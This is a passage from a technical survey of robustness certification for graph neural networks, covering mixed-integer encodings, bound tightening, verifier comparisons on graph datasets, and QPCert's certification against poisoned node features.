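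The last part of the program encodes the robustness check. Hojny and colleagues minimise the margin against a single other class. Liu and colleagues instead add a constraint that the highest score among all the other classes is at least as high as the predicted class's score. If no admissible graph satisfies this constraint, the node is robust against all the other classes at once.

### What loose bounds do

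The constants $lb$ and $ub$ must be valid but need not be tight. If the true range of $x_u$ is 0 to 4, the constraints are still correct with bounds of −100 and 100, because setting the binary variables to 0 or 1 still forces the right values. Tightness matters in the relaxation, where the solver lets edges be partly present.

For example, suppose $x_u$ can range from 0 to 4 and is 0. With bounds of 0 and 4 and an edge that is half present, the four constraints force $x_{u\to v}=0$. The 2023 encoding by Zhang and Walz's team used a single constant $M$ for both sides, in effect bounds of −4 and 4. The half-present edge can then carry any value from −2 to 2, so the relaxation gives the attacker an influence that no real edge has. Zhang, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting optimization-based molecular design with graph neural networks*, replaced the single constant with separate lower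 and upper bounds, and Hojny and colleagues use this tighter version.

ReLU units behave in much the same way. When the input to a unit is 0, its output should be 0, but with $\sigma$ free to take fractional values the output can be as high as

$$\frac{-lb\cdot ub}{ub-lb}.$$

The six-node example by Hojny and colleagues contains a unit for which the crudest method gives an input range of −9 to 9. The relaxation then allows an output of up to 4.5 when the input is 0. This maximum falls to about 2.8 with a range of −4 to 9, and to 0.8 with a range of −1 to 4.

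Errors like these add up over thousands of units and lower the relaxed minimum, so the solver has to branch many more times to prove that a node is robust, though it reaches the same verdict if it finishes.

Bounds that are too narrow are far more dangerous than loose ones, because they can exclude a real attack and produce a false certificate. Very loose bounds can also cause numerical errors. If a solver accepts $A_{uv}=10^{-6}$ as zero and the upper bound is 1,000, an edge the solver treats as absent can still carry a value of 0.001.

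Tjeng and colleagues measured how much bounds matter by removing one improvement at a time from their verifier. When they replaced the separate lower and upper bounds with a single symmetric constant, the average number of branch-and-bound nodes per image rose from about 2 to 1,279. The time spent solving the main program rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and 3% of cases timed out, up from none.

Bounds on a ReLU unit's input are most useful when they settle the unit's behavior completely. If the lower bound is at least zero, the unit always passes its input on unchanged, and if the upper bound is at most zero, it always outputs zero. Such units, which Tjeng and colleagues call stable, need no binary variable. In their experiments, verification time depended much more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Because they were trained differently, two networks with the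 same architecture and 4,804 units each had on average 121 and 546 units that might be unstable. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the first and 136 seconds for the second.

A relaxation can be strengthened by changing the formulation as well as by tightening the bounds. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) points out that the usual big-M constraints do not give the tightest possible relaxation even for a single neuron. Hojny and colleagues considered their programs too large for the stronger formulations, so they kept the big-M constraints and improved the constants in them.

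### Static tightening: bounds that respect the budget

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get bounds. It starts from the known input features and works forward one layer at a time, computing the lowest and highest values that each unit could take. For a unit at node $v$, let $\ell_u$ be the least that node $u$ can contribute if it is a neighbour. $\ell_u$ uses a feature's lower bound where its weight is positive and its upper bound where its weight is negative.

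The plain method lets the attacker choose each neighbour freely, so it adds up every negative contribution and ignores every positive one:

$$lb_{\text{plain}} = b_v + \sum_{u\in V} \min(0,\ell_u).$$

This ignores the budget. Static bounds tightening, the first of two routines by Hojny and colleagues, starts from the actual neighbours $N(v)$ and allows at most $q_v$ changes:

$$lb_{\text{static}} = b_v + \sum_{u\in N(v)} \ell_u + \min_{|S|\le q_v} \sum_{u\in S}\Delta_u,
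\qquad
\Delta_u=\begin{cases}-\ell_u & \text{if } u \text{ is a neighbour now,}\\ \ell_u & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

$\Delta_u$ is the effect of flipping the edge from $u$. Finding the best set $S$ only requires sorting these effects and taking the most negative ones, up to the budget.

Suppose a node has two neighbours that contribute at least +2 and +1, and three other nodes would contribute at least −3, −2 and −1 if they became neighbours. There is no bias, and the attacker can make one change. The plain method drops both neighbours and adds all three other nodes, which gives a lower bound of −6 but takes five changes. The static method starts from 2 + 1 = 3. Removing a neighbour would lower this by 2 or 1, and adding a node would lower it by 3, 2 or 1. The worst single change lowers it by 3, so the lower bound is 0. The unit is therefore stable, and the program can fix $\sigma=1$.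 The plain bound of −6 leaves the unit undecided unless its upper bound is zero or less.

These bounds are still pessimistic because the calculation treats each node separately. It allows the attacker to use the full local budget at every node, even if all those changes together would exceed the global budget. Bounds in deeper layers are computed from the earlier ones, so they combine changes that no single attack could make. The mixed-integer program avoids this problem because all its layers share the same edge variables and one global budget.

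Liu and colleagues extended the method to networks that take the mean or maximum over neighbours. The mean is harder because each addition or deletion also changes the divisor, so they compute the worst case separately for each possible split of the budget between additions and deletions. In an example with three existing neighbours, two possible new ones and one change allowed, the lower bound on the mean rises from −1.67 to 0.5.

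The bounds also let the verifier avoid encoding the whole network at once. It starts with a program for the last layer only, in which the inputs to that layer can take any values within their bounds. If this relaxation contains no attack, the node is robust. Otherwise the verifier adds the layer before it and solves the larger program, repeating this until it finds a proof or has encoded the whole network. Each earlier layer of a node classifier involves more of the surrounding graph, so an early proof saves a lot of computation.

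### Aggressive tightening: new bounds on each branch

As branch-and-bound proceeds, the solver fixes some edges, which makes tighter bounds possible. Aggressive bounds tightening, the second routine by Hojny and colleagues, repeats the static calculation on each branch. It updates the neighbours to reflect the edges fixed so far and allows only the remaining budget, which at node $v$ is the smaller of the remaining local and global budgets.

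If two changes are allowed at the same node as before, the static lower bound becomes 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, so the unit is no longer stable. On a branch where the solver rules out adding the node that contributes −3, the worst two changes lower the sum by 2 each, and the bound rises to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. If the solver also keeps the neighbour that contributes +2, the worst remaining changes lower the sum by 2 and 1. The bound is then 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and the unit becomes stable. Neither restriction uses any of the budget, because both leave the graph unchanged.

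The new bounds are valid only on that branch and the branches below it, so Hojny and colleagues add them as local cutting planes, which are constraints that apply only to that part of the search tree. They add a constraint only if the current relaxed solution violates it. SCIP supports local cutting planes but Gurobi does not, so they tested aggressive tightening only in SCIP.

Tighter bounds do not always save time, because the extra constraints make each relaxation slower to solve and can make an attack harder to find. In the experiments, aggressive tightening was about as fast overall as static tightening. On 44 robust cases from MUTAG, the static bounds were also compared with bounds computed by solving a separate linear program for each one. The static bounds were on average 7% wider in the first layer, 22% wider in the second and 57% wider in the third. Computing the tighter bounds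 took an average of 100 minutes per case and shortened the solving time by only about five seconds.

Budget-aware bounds can also work without a mixed-integer solver. The search by Lu and colleagues fixes one edge at a time and deducts one from the budget whenever it flips an edge. Their test must give a definite answer once the budget reaches zero, so a small budget keeps the search small. With 20 undecided edges and a budget of two, the search makes at most 421 calls to the test instead of about a million. Still, they describe exact verification as limited to very small GNNs, with around three layers.

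### Why edge changes defeat standard bound propagation

Interval arithmetic is crude because it does not track how units depend on each other. Suppose two neighbours send the same value $x$, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. Verifiers for ordinary networks have better methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, which express the bounds on each unit as linear functions of earlier units, so that $x$ cancels out.

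This works only if each layer is a fixed linear function of the one before, apart from the ReLU. When edges can change, the difference in the example becomes $A_1x-A_2x$, which is no longer always 0, since deleting one of the edges leaves $x$ or $-x$, and no longer linear in the unknowns. Hojny and colleagues developed their two tightening routines because of this loss of linearity. If the attacker can change only features, the edges are constants, so a message-passing layer becomes an ordinary network layer and the methods used for image classifiers apply directly.

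### Degree normalisation in graph convolutional networks

The encoding by Hojny and colleagues assumes that the weights $w_{u\to v}$ are constant. This holds for networks that simply sum over neighbours, but not for a GCN whose edges can change. A GCN divides the message from $u$ to $v$ by $\sqrt{\hat d_u \hat d_v}$, where $\hat d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ plus one, so changing an edge at $u$ rescales every message that $u$ sends. When the edges are variables, $\hat d_u$ and $\hat d_v$ are unknowns under a square root in a denominator, and the constraints above no longer describe the network. The software from Zhang and colleagues' paper on augmenting molecular design supports GCN layers only when the graph is fixed.

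Normalisation also enlarges the part of the graph that the program has to cover. In a two-layer GCN, deleting an edge between a node two steps from the target and a node three steps away affects the target's prediction, whereas it would have no effect in a two-layer network that sums over neighbours. If the nearer node has three neighbours, the deletion reduces its $\hat d_u$ from 4 to 3 and makes its message towards the target about 15% larger. The program for a two-layer GCN therefore has to include edges that reach three steps out.

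A network that takes the mean over neighbours avoids this second problem because it divides only by the degree of the receiving node, whose edges are already in the program. The program still needs a variable for that degree, so Liu and colleagues add one and require that the degree times the mean equal the sum over neighbours.

Earlier researchers obtained certificates for GCNs under edge changes with other kinds of optimisation. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes a bilinear program by Zügner and Günnemann for edge deletions, and a method by Jin and colleagues for classifying whole graphs with a single GCN layer. With one layer, the degree of the receiving node is easier to handle because it is a positive factor that multiplies the whole input to the ReLU, so it can move outside the ReLU without changing the result.

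## How large is the gap for test-time attacks?

An exact program leaves a gap only when it runs out of time, so the share of undecided cases is an upper limit on the gap. The gap can be smaller because the papers usually count all graphs or nodes, including those the network misclassifies without any attack.

### Protein and molecule graphs with a two-hour limit

Hojny and colleagues tested their programs on two collections of small graphs. ENZYMES contains 600 protein graphs in six classes, with 33 nodes each on average, and MUTAG contains 188 molecules in two classes. The network was a three-layer GraphSAGE, a common GNN design, with sum aggregation over neighbours. The attacker could add and delete edges up to a global budget, which ranged from 1% to 10% of the graph's edges in steps of 1%, so each graph appears ten times in the results. A constant $s$ of 2, 3 or 4 controlled how many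 edges could change at any one node.

The table shows the outcomes for ENZYMES. "Plain" bounds ignore the budget and "static" bounds respect it.

| Local limit | Solver and bounds | Certified | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=2$ | SCIP, plain | 58.2% | 36.1% | 5.7% |
| $s=2$ | SCIP, static | 59.6% | 38.9% | 1.4% |
| $s=2$ | Gurobi, static | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| $s=4$ | SCIP, plain | 7.6% | 43.3% | 49.1% |
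| $s=4$ | SCIP, static | 8.5% | 59.4% | 32.0% |
| $s=4$ | Gurobi, static | 9.7% | 80.0% | 10.4% |

With $s=2$, the plain program in SCIP left 336 of 5,915 cases undecided after two hours. Static tightening reduced this to 84, and running the tightened program in Gurobi reduced it to 20. With only 20 cases undecided, the share of robust predictions was between 60.0% and 60.3%, so the certificate was almost tight.

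The certificates were much less tight against a stronger attacker. With $s=4$, Gurobi left 611 of 5,901 cases undecided and certified only 570, so the share of robust predictions could be between 9.7% and 20.0%. The $s=2$ setting was probably easier because the local limits left the attacker so few options. The number of graphs proved robust in that setting fell from 453 at a global budget of 1% to 338 at 5%, but only to 331 at 9%, because a larger global budget hardly helps the attacker once the local limits bind.

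With $s=4$ and static bounds, SCIP left 1,889 cases undecided. Gurobi found attacks in at least 1,212 of these, and the solvers together proved 73 of them robust. Most of SCIP's gap therefore came from attacks it had not found in time, which made the upper bound too high. Running an ordinary attack alongside the solver might have closed much of this gap with far less computation.

On MUTAG with $s=2$, static tightening left none of 1,589 cases undecided, but only 44 (2.8%) were robust. The gap was zero because nearly every prediction was breakable. The solver usually only had to find an attack, and tight bounds help little with that. In Gurobi, they raised the average solving time on MUTAG from 35 to 60 seconds but lowered it on ENZYMES from 86 to 75 seconds.

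### Dropped cases and unchecked classes

With $s=2$, Hojny and colleagues dropped 85 of the 6,000 ENZYMES cases and 291 of the 1,880 MUTAG cases because of the Gurobi errors described earlier. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug, but the researchers did not have time to repeat all the experiments before publication.

More cases were dropped than timed out. If all the dropped cases counted as undecided, Gurobi's undecided share would rise from 0.3% to 1.8% on ENZYMES and from zero to 15.5% on MUTAG. This count is pessimistic, since at least one solver may have solved many of them correctly.

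A disagreement in a later comparison is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues compared their verifier, RobLight, with SCIP-MPNN, the software by Hojny and colleagues, and avoided the Gurobi bug by using SCIP. In one test, they checked whether deleting a single edge could change a four-layer network's prediction on Cora to one particular other class. RobLight decided all 2,708 nodes and found 194 attackable. SCIP-MPNN decided 2,699 and found 158 attackable. Its nine undecided nodes can explain at most nine of the 36 extra attackable nodes, so the two tools must have given opposite answers on at least 27 nodes.

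GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, also found 194 attackable nodes in this test, although it left 480 undecided. An error in SCIP-MPNN or its setup is therefore the more likely explanation, but the counts do not show the cause. The disagreement affects about 1% of nodes, three times the share that SCIP-MPNN left undecided.

The single-class check matters far more. ENZYMES has six classes, so the check leaves four alternatives untested. Lu and colleagues ran both versions of the test on a four-layer network. When the attacker could change one edge, 354 of 600 predictions (59%) were certified robust against the single class, but only 109 (18%) against all five.

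Lu and colleagues tested a different network, so their ratio does not apply to the earlier results. But it is a good reason not to read the 60% for ENZYMES as the share of predictions that no admissible change can alter. Checking the other classes would probably reveal more attacks. That would lower both bounds, by an amount that can't be estimated from the gap between the two original figures.

### Three and four layers

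Exact verification has been easiest for shallow node classifiers. For two-layer networks on Cora and CiteSeer, Hojny and colleagues determined whether each of 6,020 nodes was robust, taking about a tenth of a second per node. They certified 82% of predictions on Cora and 88% on CiteSeer, with no gap. The attacker could only delete edges, and the test again covered one alternative class.

Each additional layer makes a node's prediction depend on more of the surrounding graph. Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks with 32 units per node and a limit of 300 seconds per case. To compare GNNev with SCIP-MPNN, they used the same single-class check and allowed only deletions. GNNev settled every node on Cora for budgets from 1 to 50 deletions, and left at most 17 of 3,312 CiteSeer nodes undecided at any budget. SCIP-MPNN left at most two Cora nodes and seven CiteSeer nodes undecided, and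 it settled more nodes than GNNev at the largest CiteSeer budget.

ENZYMES was a different story. These are GNNev's results for its 600 graphs:

| Deletions allowed | Certified | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 399 | 96 | 105 |
| 5 | 43 | 109 | 448 |
| 10 | 9 | 201 | 390 |
| 50 | 2 | 542 | 56 |

The undecided share rises and then falls as the number of allowed deletions grows. With one deletion there are few possibilities to rule out, and with fifty almost any search will find an attack. With five deletions, the robust share could be anywhere from 7% to 82%, a gap of 75 points, even though the program encodes the network exactly. SCIP-MPNN settled only 35 of the 600 graphs at that budget.

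SCIP-MPNN looks much looser in Liu and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, where static tightening in Gurobi left 0.3% of ENZYMES cases undecided. Liu and colleagues gave each case five minutes instead of two hours and used layers twice as wide. The undecided share depends on the network, the attack budget and the time limit at least as much as on the encoding, so calling a verifier "tight" in general makes little sense.

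RobLight, which uses no mixed-integer solver, shows how much of the gap can be due to running time alone. Lu and colleagues tested it against GNNev on four-layer node classifiers with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, this time checking every alternative class. Both tools had 300 seconds per case. Their undecided shares were:

| Graph and aggregation | GNNev | RobLight |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 25.0% | 0.06% |
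| Cora, maximum | 34.5% | 0.2% |
| Cora, mean | 31.0% | 0% |
| CiteSeer, sum | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| CiteSeer, maximum | 16.8% | 0.3% |
| CiteSeer, mean | 11.6% | 0.1% |

RobLight was also much faster on the cases it solved. For sum aggregation on Cora, it averaged 0.22 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for GNNev.

RobLight settled almost every case, so its results show where GNNev's gap came from. With ten deletions and sum aggregation on Cora, GNNev proved 35.6% of predictions robust and found no successful attack on 61.7%, a gap of 26.1 points. RobLight narrowed this range to 53.6–53.8%. About 18 points of GNNev's gap therefore came from robust predictions it had failed to prove, and about 8 points came from attacks it had missed. On ENZYMES, by contrast, most of SCIP's gap came from missed attacks.

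### Why a simpler search was faster

RobLight is fast partly because of the order in which it calculates bounds. Suppose a neighbour sends two features, both equal to 1, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The neighbour contributes 0 whether or not the edge exists. If a verifier bounds the two sums over neighbours first, each can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so their difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, as if the attacker could delete the edge for one feature and keep it for the other. RobLight does the subtraction first, gets 0, and then accounts for the possible deletion. This works for sums and means but not for maxima, which is why Lu and colleagues found maximum aggregation the hardest for RobLight.

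RobLight also stores its intermediate results, updates only the nodes that an edge affects, and starts with the edges closest to the target. Lu and colleagues summarise the effect on the search with a ratio $\alpha$, defined so that the number of calls to RobLight's fast test is

$$2^{\alpha(|F|+1)},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of edges the attacker may change. A search through every possibility has an $\alpha$ close to 1. For sum aggregation on Cora, the average was 0.29. At that ratio, 20 edges take about 70 calls instead of a million or more. The growth is still exponential, though, and 100 edges would take about 650 million calls. The average also covers only nodes that slower versions of RobLight could solve, so harder nodes may have a higher ratio.

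Budget-aware bounds greatly helped the mixed-integer programs but made little difference to RobLight. They barely reduced the number of calls and took extra time to calculate.

RobLight can also find the exact robustness radius, the largest number of deletions that leaves a prediction unchanged. On Cora with sum aggregation, 580 of 2,708 predictions could be changed by a single deletion, while 1,447 stayed the same under any set of deletions. Only 17 nodes were unresolved after ten minutes. The threat model partly explains why so many predictions are fully robust. Messages travel in one direction along each edge, Cora's nodes have only two incoming edges on average, and deletions cannot change the prediction for a node with no incoming edges.

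Fewer predictions are robust when the model classifies whole graphs and the attacker can also add edges. Lu and colleagues allowed up to five changes per graph and gave each solver ten minutes per case. Across all budgets, RobLight settled 3,556 of 3,600 ENZYMES cases against every alternative class, but only 160 were robust. Against only one alternative class, RobLight settled 3,385 cases and SCIP-MPNN settled 672.

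### The threat models behind the solved counts

Edge additions remain a problem for large graphs. Liu and colleagues tested them on node classifiers, but the list of possible additions included only one randomly chosen missing edge per node, so the results don't cover an attacker who can connect any two nodes. Under this restriction, GNNev settled every case on Cora and on two fraud-detection graphs, from Amazon and the review site Yelp. On CiteSeer, with maximum aggregation, the number of undecided nodes rose from 2 at a budget of one addition to 152 at a budget of ten.

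The fraud results also leave out the best-connected accounts and reviews. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 nodes from each of these graphs, choosing only correctly classified nodes that had between 2 and 200 others within three steps. Nodes with larger neighbourhoods would produce larger programs and probably more timeouts. A fraud-detection system has to handle those nodes too, and Amazon may have many of them, since it has 351,216 edges among 11,944 nodes.

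The aggregation function also affects the difficulty. On Yelp, even after tightening, the possible inputs to a third-layer unit spanned an average range of 712 with sum aggregation and 12 with mean aggregation. A wider range makes the solver's first relaxation looser. However, Liu and colleagues found that networks using mean aggregation were usually easier to attack through edge deletions, so the narrower range does not make mean aggregation the safer choice.

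Feature changes are easier to verify exactly because the edges stay fixed. On Amazon and Yelp, GNNev settled every case in which the attacker could change a single feature, so there was no gap. For one of these features, the attack succeeded on 75.8% of nodes.

Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks larger than four layers with 32 units per node in each hidden layer. RobLight covers only edge changes and, as Liu and colleagues point out, does not produce a proof that separate software can check. Mixed-integer methods can in principle produce one. Exact verifiers have returned wrong answers and contradicted each other, so an independently checkable proof may be worth some extra running time.

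### What the relaxed certificates give up

Most earlier certificates for GNNs are relaxations, which need less computation than an exact search.

Zügner and Günnemann's *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) deals with changes to node features in a GCN whose edges are fixed. In such a network, only the ReLU units are non-linear. If a unit's input $\bar x$ can lie on either side of zero, between $lb$ and $ub$, the relaxation lets its output $y$ take any value in a triangle:

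$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge \bar x,\qquad y \le \frac{ub\,(\bar x - lb)}{ub-lb}.$$

The real output always lies on one of the triangle's two lower sides. A mixed-integer solver starts with this triangle and then branches. Zügner and Günnemann's method does not branch, so it solves a linear program.

Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second problem in which any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the first problem's minimum. A certificate can therefore use an approximate dual solution instead of finding the best one. The proof remains valid, but the bound may be even looser.

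Bojchevski and Günnemann's *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) introduced the first certificate for changes to the graph itself. It applies to networks that first compute scores from each node's own features and then spread them along the edges. The edges affect only the second step, which is linear, so the method avoids the products of edges and hidden values that make other GNNs hard to certify. It handles both local and global budgets, although Hojny and colleagues note that the guarantees are looser with a global budget.

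For edge deletions in a GCN, Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate keeps the products of edge weights and hidden values. This makes the program bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either set of variables when the other is fixed. The certificate relaxes the weights, letting them vary continuously within limits instead of taking only the values that real deletions produce.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* describes Jin and colleagues' 2020 certificate for graph classification as combining linearisation with dualisation. Linearisation replaces the ReLU with linear bounds. Dualisation replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it, which can introduce errors even when the network is modelled exactly.

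A budget gives a simple illustration of how this happens. Suppose the attacker may make one change. The margin is 1 after no change or one change, but −3 after two, so the prediction is robust. Now drop the budget, charge the attacker $\lambda$ for a second change, and give a credit of $\lambda$ for making none. The three outcomes become

$$1-\lambda,\qquad 1,\qquad -3+\lambda.$$

For any penalty $\lambda \ge 0$, the smallest of these is a valid lower bound on the true margin. The best penalty is 2, which gives a bound of −1. The certificate fails because the penalty lets the attacker average a graph with no changes and a graph with two, which uses one change on average.

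Another approach passes whole sets of possible values through the network. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) does this with polyhedra, which are regions bounded by linear inequalities, and covers both single nodes and the collective robustness of a graph. Polyhedra preserve some of the relationships between units that intervals lose, but they can only enclose a ReLU's output approximately. The method can sometimes also find a counterexample, which shows that an attack exists in a case that was otherwise undecided.

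For uncertain edges, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff use polynomial zonotopes, sets in which each value is a polynomial in a few shared unknowns. If an uncertain edge $e$ carries a value $x$ to two units, both contain the term $ex$, which cancels exactly when the next layer subtracts one unit from the other. The method still has to approximate the ReLU, and because the unknowns are continuous, the set includes edges that are only partly present. Liu and colleagues therefore class the method as approximate.

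The published results cannot be used to rank these methods by the share of cases they leave undecided, because the certificates cover different networks and attacks. For example, a method that handles feature changes in a GCN cannot be scored on edge additions in GraphSAGE. The fairest comparison would run a relaxation and an exact verifier on the same small network and count the robust predictions that the relaxation failed to certify.

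### Training a network to be easier to certify

Researchers can also reduce the undecided share by changing the network's weights. A relaxed certificate gives a lower bound on the margin, and training can raise that bound. Each training step of Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 method samples 20 labelled nodes, takes the part of the graph within two edges of them, and recalculates the bounds on their units. A variant also samples unlabelled nodes. For edge changes, Bojchevski and Günnemann report that robust training increased both the number of certified nodes and accuracy.

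Training of this kind can make predictions more robust, or it can make existing robustness easier to prove, for example by leaving fewer ReLU units whose inputs might fall on either side of zero. Tjeng and colleagues had already shown that the second effect can be strong. Two of their image classifiers were the same size, but one took almost forty times as long to verify because of how they were trained.

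The certified share can rise because more nodes are robust or because the certificate covers more of the robust nodes, and the share alone does not show which happened. Suppose a certificate covers 40 of 100 nodes before robust training and 70 afterwards, while an attack breaks 20 nodes both times. The undecided share drops from 40% to 10%. The number of robust nodes was between 40 and 80 before training and is between 70 and 80 afterwards, so it may have risen by as many as 40 or fallen by as many as 10.

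An exact verifier could settle the question for a small network. But Hojny, Liu, Lu and their colleagues all used standard training, so their shares of undecided cases do not measure how much robust training would help an exact verifier finish in time.

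## How does QPCert certify against poisoned features, and where does it lose precision?

Programs for test-time attacks treat the network's weights as constants, but a poisoning certificate has to describe training as well as prediction. QPCert (Gosch et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) does this for attackers who change node features but not edges or labels. It also covers backdoor attacks.

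QPCert reduces certification to a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that a standard solver can handle. Most steps in this reduction are exact for very wide networks. QPCert loses precision when it replaces the features with intervals.

### Two nested problems

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the sign of the network's score determines the class. Let $\hat p_t$ be the score of test node $t$ after training on clean data. The attacker's problem is

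$$\min_{\tilde X}\ \mathrm{sgn}(\hat p_t)\, f_{\theta(\tilde X)}(t)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta(\tilde X)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L(\theta;\tilde X).$$

$\tilde X$ ranges over all feature matrices in which the features of each node the attacker controls change by at most δ. The problem is nested in the same way as for label poisoning, but the attacker changes features instead of labels. If the minimum is positive, no admissible poisoning changes the prediction.

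Nested optimization problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, and training a neural network is not convex. One alternative is to bound the weights after each training update, but *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that such bounds become vacuous within a few iterations. QPCert instead replaces the network with an equivalent model whose training problem is convex.

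### A wide network as a support vector machine

That model is a support vector machine (SVM), which scores a test node by comparing it with the $m$ labelled nodes:

$$f(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of node $i$, and the kernel entry $Q_{ti}$ measures how similar nodes $t$ and $i$ are. Training sets the multipliers $\alpha_i$, each between 0 and a constant $C$. A larger $C$ penalises training errors more heavily.

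The SVM matches a network only if $Q$ is the network's NTK. The NTK's entry for two nodes is the expected inner product, at random initialisation, of the gradients of the network's outputs at those nodes with respect to the weights. The entry is large when a weight change that raises one output also raises the other.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, proved the match. They considered networks trained with the soft-margin loss, which penalises every training point whose margin $y_i f(x_i)$ is below 1 and also penalises large weights in the last layer. As the width goes to infinity, the NTK stops changing during training, and the output at any point $x$ follows

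$$\frac{df(x)}{d\tau} = -f(x) + C\sum_{i:\;y_i f(x_i)<1} y_i\,Q(x,x_i),$$

where $\tau$ is training time. An SVM trained by gradient descent follows the same equation, so if both start from the same outputs, they reach the same solution. In one experiment, a three-layer network of width 10,000, trained on 128 images of handwritten zeros and ones, closely tracked its SVM. Gosch and colleagues extended the proof to GNNs by showing that the kernels of the graph networks they study also stay constant.

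The $O(\ln h/\sqrt h)$ error mentioned earlier, where $h$ is the width of the narrowest layer, doesn't determine how wide a given network must be. In Chen and colleagues' explicit bound, the error also grows with depth and the number of training points, and shrinks with stronger regularisation. That bound assumes a smooth loss, but the soft-margin loss has a kink at a margin of 1. A certified margin barely above zero is therefore weak evidence that a finite network is robust, unless someone has shown that the network's width error is smaller than that margin.

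Certifying the equivalent SVM instead of the network itself still has a large benefit. Chen and colleagues compared certificates for test-time changes to zeros and ones. A standard interval method applied directly to a two-layer network gave an average certified radius of 0.0074 at width 1,000 and 0.0003 at width 1,000,000. Interval bounds on the kernel of the equivalent SVM gave 0.0081.

### Optimality conditions in place of training

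Training the SVM means solving a convex problem in the multipliers:

$$\min_{0\le\alpha_i\le C}\ -\sum_i\alpha_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}y_iy_j\alpha_i\alpha_jQ_{ij}.$$

The poisoned features enter only through the kernel, so write $\tilde Q$ for the kernel after poisoning. For a convex problem like this one, a set of multipliers is optimal exactly when there are non-negative numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$ such that, for every labelled node,

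$$\sum_j y_iy_j\alpha_j\tilde Q_{ij}=1+u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i)=0.$$

The sum on the left is the margin of node $i$. If it exceeds 1, $u_i$ is the excess and $\alpha_i=0$, so the node has no influence on predictions. If it falls short of 1, $v_i$ is the shortfall and $\alpha_i$ takes its maximum value, $C$. Only a node with a margin of exactly 1 can have an $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$.

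Replacing the inner problem with these conditions turns the attacker's problem into a single-level problem with the same optimum. The proof requires a point that strictly satisfies all the inner constraints, such as $\alpha_i=C/2$ for every node.

The products $u_i\alpha_i$ and $v_i(C-\alpha_i)$ are not linear, but each condition is really an either-or choice. Two binary variables per node, $a_i$ and $b_i$, can express it with big-M constraints:

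$$u_i\le M^u_i a_i,\quad \alpha_i\le C(1-a_i),\qquad v_i\le M^v_i b_i,\quad C-\alpha_i\le C(1-b_i).$$

Setting $a_i=1$ lets $u_i$ be positive and forces $\alpha_i$ to 0, while $b_i=1$ lets $v_i$ be positive and forces $\alpha_i$ to $C$.

As in the programs for edge changes, constants that are too small could produce a false certificate. For general nested problems, checking that the constants are large enough is at least as hard as solving the original problem. It is easy for the SVM because every multiplier lies between 0 and $C$ and every kernel entry has known limits. These limits bound the margin of node $i$ below by $LB_i$ and above by $UB_i$, and Gosch and colleagues prove that $M^u_i=UB_i-1$ and $M^v_i=1-LB_i$ are large enough.

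### Interval bounds on the kernel

The limits on the kernel come from the features. For a GCN with one hidden layer, the kernel is

$$Q=S(\Sigma\odot\dot E)S^\top+S\,E\,S^\top,\qquad \Sigma=S\,XX^\top S^\top,$$

where $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. $E$ and $\dot E$ account for the ReLU units and depend only on $\Sigma$. Multiplying by $S$ averages over neighbours, so the kernel entry for two labelled nodes also depends on the features of unlabelled nodes near them.

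Features appear in the kernel only as inner products $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$, the entries of $XX^\top$. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most δ, which is the $\ell_\infty$ version of the budget. If the attacker controls node $i$ but not node $j$, the inner product can move by at most $\delta\|x_j\|_1$, where $\|x_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $j$'s features. If the attacker controls both, the limit is

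$$\delta\|x_i\|_1+\delta\|x_j\|_1+\delta^2 d$$

for $d$ features. QPCert pushes these limits through the kernel formula, which gives an interval $[Q^L_{ij},Q^U_{ij}]$ for every entry. The calculation lets every node that the attacker might control move at once. Gosch and colleagues warn that this is too pessimistic if many nodes are unverified but the attacker can reach only a few of them.

The products $\alpha_j\tilde Q_{ij}$ are the last obstacle. QPCert replaces each with a new variable $Z_{ij}$, which leads to the final program:

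$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \mathrm{sgn}(\hat p_t)\sum_{j}y_jZ_{tj}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \alpha_jQ^L_{ij}\le Z_{ij}\le\alpha_jQ^U_{ij},\\
& \sum_j y_iy_jZ_{ij}=1+u_i-v_i,
\end{aligned}
$$

together with the big-M constraints and the limits on $\alpha$, $u$ and $v$. If the minimum is positive, the prediction for node $t$ is robust.

Gosch and colleagues count $(m+1)^2+5m$ variables, of which $2m$ are binary. This count is slightly too high because the program doesn't use $m+1$ of the $Z$ entries. On Cora-MLb, the two-class version of Cora-ML, 20 labelled nodes give 541 variables, 40 of them binary. Certifying one node usually took between a few seconds and a minute on Cora-MLb, but could take up to ten hours on the full seven-class graph.

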